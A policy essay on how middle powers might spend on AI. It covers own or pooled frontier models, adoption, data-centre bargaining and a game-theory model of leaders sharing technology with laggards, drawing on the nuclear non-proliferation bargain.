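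Open models now lag the frontier by four to eight months, which suggests a fairly small premium. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger premium, and the world could move from Transform or Die to Chokepoint World even if the followers don't slow down.

### Four ways to spend

Middle powers have four main options, each with its own threshold. The programmes in the table differ enormously in size.

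| Option | What it must reach | A real programme | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model of one's own | Enough chips, staff and money to stay near the leaders | South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | About ₩530 billion ($390 million), pledged in 2025 |
| A pooled frontier project | The same, plus partners who keep paying | The European Union's AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money, 2026 tender |
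| Use and adaptation | Dependable access to a good model, and people able to apply it | The European Commission's Apply AI strategy | About €1 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Bargaining through a scarce input | Something the leader can't replace quickly | The Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi | One gigawatt of computing, under construction in 2025 |

South Korea's project shows how much the threshold depends on the goal. The country produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings calls this striking given the difference in resources, but Korean models don't match the best ones. A few hundred million dollars can evidently produce a respectable national model, though a frontier model costs far more. Since anyone can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good as the leaders', a government needs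 a further reason to train its own general-purpose model, such as language or security.

Japan's Noetra initiative, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, has the narrower goal of building models for robots and factories, where Japan has decades of data that others cannot easily copy. However, Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still interrupt its supply.

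The clearest all-or-nothing argument is about the pooled project. After the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* for a real frontier laboratory outside the United States. He puts the cost to a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. According to guywj's reply, *The Future's Not Set*, Leicht dismisses anything less ambitious as self-deception. There, guywj praises the essay but fears it could become a case for doing nothing.

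If Leicht's $500 billion is a true threshold, Europe's gigafactories are a waste of money as an attempt to reach the frontier, because €30 billion is about 7% of that. But evidence for a threshold should come from competitors who spent less and failed, and Alibaba's models are among the most popular in the world on a budget about a tenth of Leicht's figure. A coalition might not be able to keep its costs as low as Chinese companies do, and it might refuse to distil American models. Still, $500 billion looks more like the price of matching the leaders than the smallest useful investment. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models in the next few years by pooling computing power they have or could soon get, but would need much more investment to keep up.

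A pool also needs partners who stay, as in the example of the joint laboratory. European governments still argue over which country will host the computers and whose company will lead. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association and no product that any one party was responsible for. Washington could also make it harder for countries to join a pool. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, says that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, can't also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it.

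Spending on the use of AI has the lowest threshold, since even a single hospital can benefit from a tool that reads scans. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Governments can also pay for this from existing procurement budgets. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to suitable AI systems would create €20 billion of demand, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. The weakness is that a country that has rebuilt its services around a foreign model suffers more if it loses access.

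Bargaining is meant to secure that access, and a country could offer fast connection to electricity, which may be the input that American companies lack most. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt data centre a year sooner is worth over $5 billion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht put the benchmark for a big data centre at 18 to 24 months, so a country that takes four years has little to offer.

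The bargain also has to hold after the data centre is built. By then the host has spent its money, and although it can cut off the electricity, the American side can withhold new chips and models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. Her objection applies more strongly to data centres, which companies can build elsewhere, than to Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, which the American industry already depends on and would need years to replace.

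### When a leader pays a laggard to stay out

A country that is behind may also be able to get something in return for holding back. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between two states towards a transformative AI that would greatly benefit the first to find it and harm the other. Research along the way produces useful discoveries, but also accidents that hurt both states.

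The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the bargain resembles the nuclear one. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is sure of finishing first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

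Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If the laggard gives up the race in exchange for the leader's technology, it gains 20 from that technology and the research it no longer has to do, but loses its chance of winning. It accepts only if that chance is below 20%. The leader gains the chance the laggard gives up but loses 8 by sharing, after allowing for the accidents avoided, so it offers the deal only if that chance is above 8%. The two would agree only when the laggard's chance of winning is between 8% and 20%.

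Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would break the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the simple example, if first place were worth only 15 more than second, the leader would share only with a rival that had a better than even chance of winning, which no laggard has. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in their example, the laggard became willing to give up however far behind it was, but the leader was no longer worried enough to share.

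A country far behind the leader drops out without being paid if research has little immediate benefit. But if its accidents would do enough damage, the leader may agree to share with it, however large the gap.

Offering a laggard technology is often a better way to get it to leave the race than offering cash. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind every year, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would return to the race before then. The leader can foresee that return, so the deal may never start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal.

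The same threat can make the deal work without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but it can't use its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better not to cheat. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on each fixed date. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating. Each version hides only one side's actions, so neither shows that a deal could survive if both sides' actions were hidden.

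The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without them objected and won guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had judged several of these countries able to build a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Alliances also helped limit the spread, though, and in some studies, countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to seek weapons. AI may be a harder case, because a model that helps run a factory may also help its owner build a better model.

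Middle powers are probably too far behind for the United States to offer them anything to leave a race to superintelligence. A coalition that could stay four months behind and publish its models would have more bargaining power. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that such a follower would give every dangerous American capability to the whole world four months later, and undercut companies that depend on selling exclusive models. He concluded that Washington would resist the plan. The coalition could therefore offer to drop it in return for concessions, so partial investment would have value even if nobody finished the model. But Washington might find it easier to withhold chips than to share technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more cooperative approach, in which countries would get access to advanced chips as a reward for joining an agreement.

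### Domination or a reliable ally

The best argument for going all in is military. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. If so, coming second would be disastrous. Suppose a $500 billion coalition raised its members' chance of escaping domination by 5 percentage points. It would be worth the money if they valued their independence at more than $10 trillion, roughly what the G7 countries other than the United States produce in six months. Many people would value it at far more.

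The calculation is a serious reason to spend heavily, but it depends on the 5 points. If the project would finish after the leader had become unstoppable, it would add nothing, and the same money might protect the coalition better in cyber defence, secure nuclear forces or control of a chokepoint. Even the boldest plan for middle powers is a partial investment relative to what they could spend, since $125 billion a year is only about 0.6% of those six countries' output.

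A country with a dependable ally, by contrast, can let the ally compete. Stafford and Trager note that countries under a nuclear umbrella accept risks that great powers wouldn't when giving up weapons. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists aligning with one of the AI superpowers as one of four approaches. If the ally shares its best models and would defend the country, second place is worth nearly as much as first, and duplicating the ally's work would be wasteful.

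The June cut-off weakens this case. Leicht thinks Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hadn't seriously considered the effect on its allies, so a friendly ally can still be unreliable. But the cut-off lasted only weeks, which is a better argument for keeping a backup model than for trying to build a frontier one. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year to a country, a downloaded model would preserve 60% of that value during a cut-off, and keeping it ready costs 3 a year. The backup is worth having if the country expects to lose access for more than 5% of the year, or about 18 days. Chatham House considers foreign open models much safer to rely on than foreign closed ones, but says they still leave a country dependent on developers who may stop releasing them.

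Some of the facts that would decide between these cases are measurable. Governments could test how well last year's models defend computer networks against this year's. If the older models usually lose, a lag of some months is a military danger and the argument for a pooled project becomes much stronger. If they usually hold out, most countries can safely stay behind the frontier. Governments can judge Washington's reliability as an ally by how often it restricts access, how much warning it gives, and whether it starts to demand unrelated concessions in return. If a laboratory outside the United States and China can stay within six months of the frontier on tens of billions of dollars, Leicht's threshold is too high.

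Europe's first gigafactories won't open until about mid-2028, and Noetra expects its main robotics model around 2030. If AI begins to improve itself quickly before these projects are finished, they will come too late to affect who leads, and middle powers will have to rely on the chipmaking machines, memory chips and power stations they already have for bargaining power.
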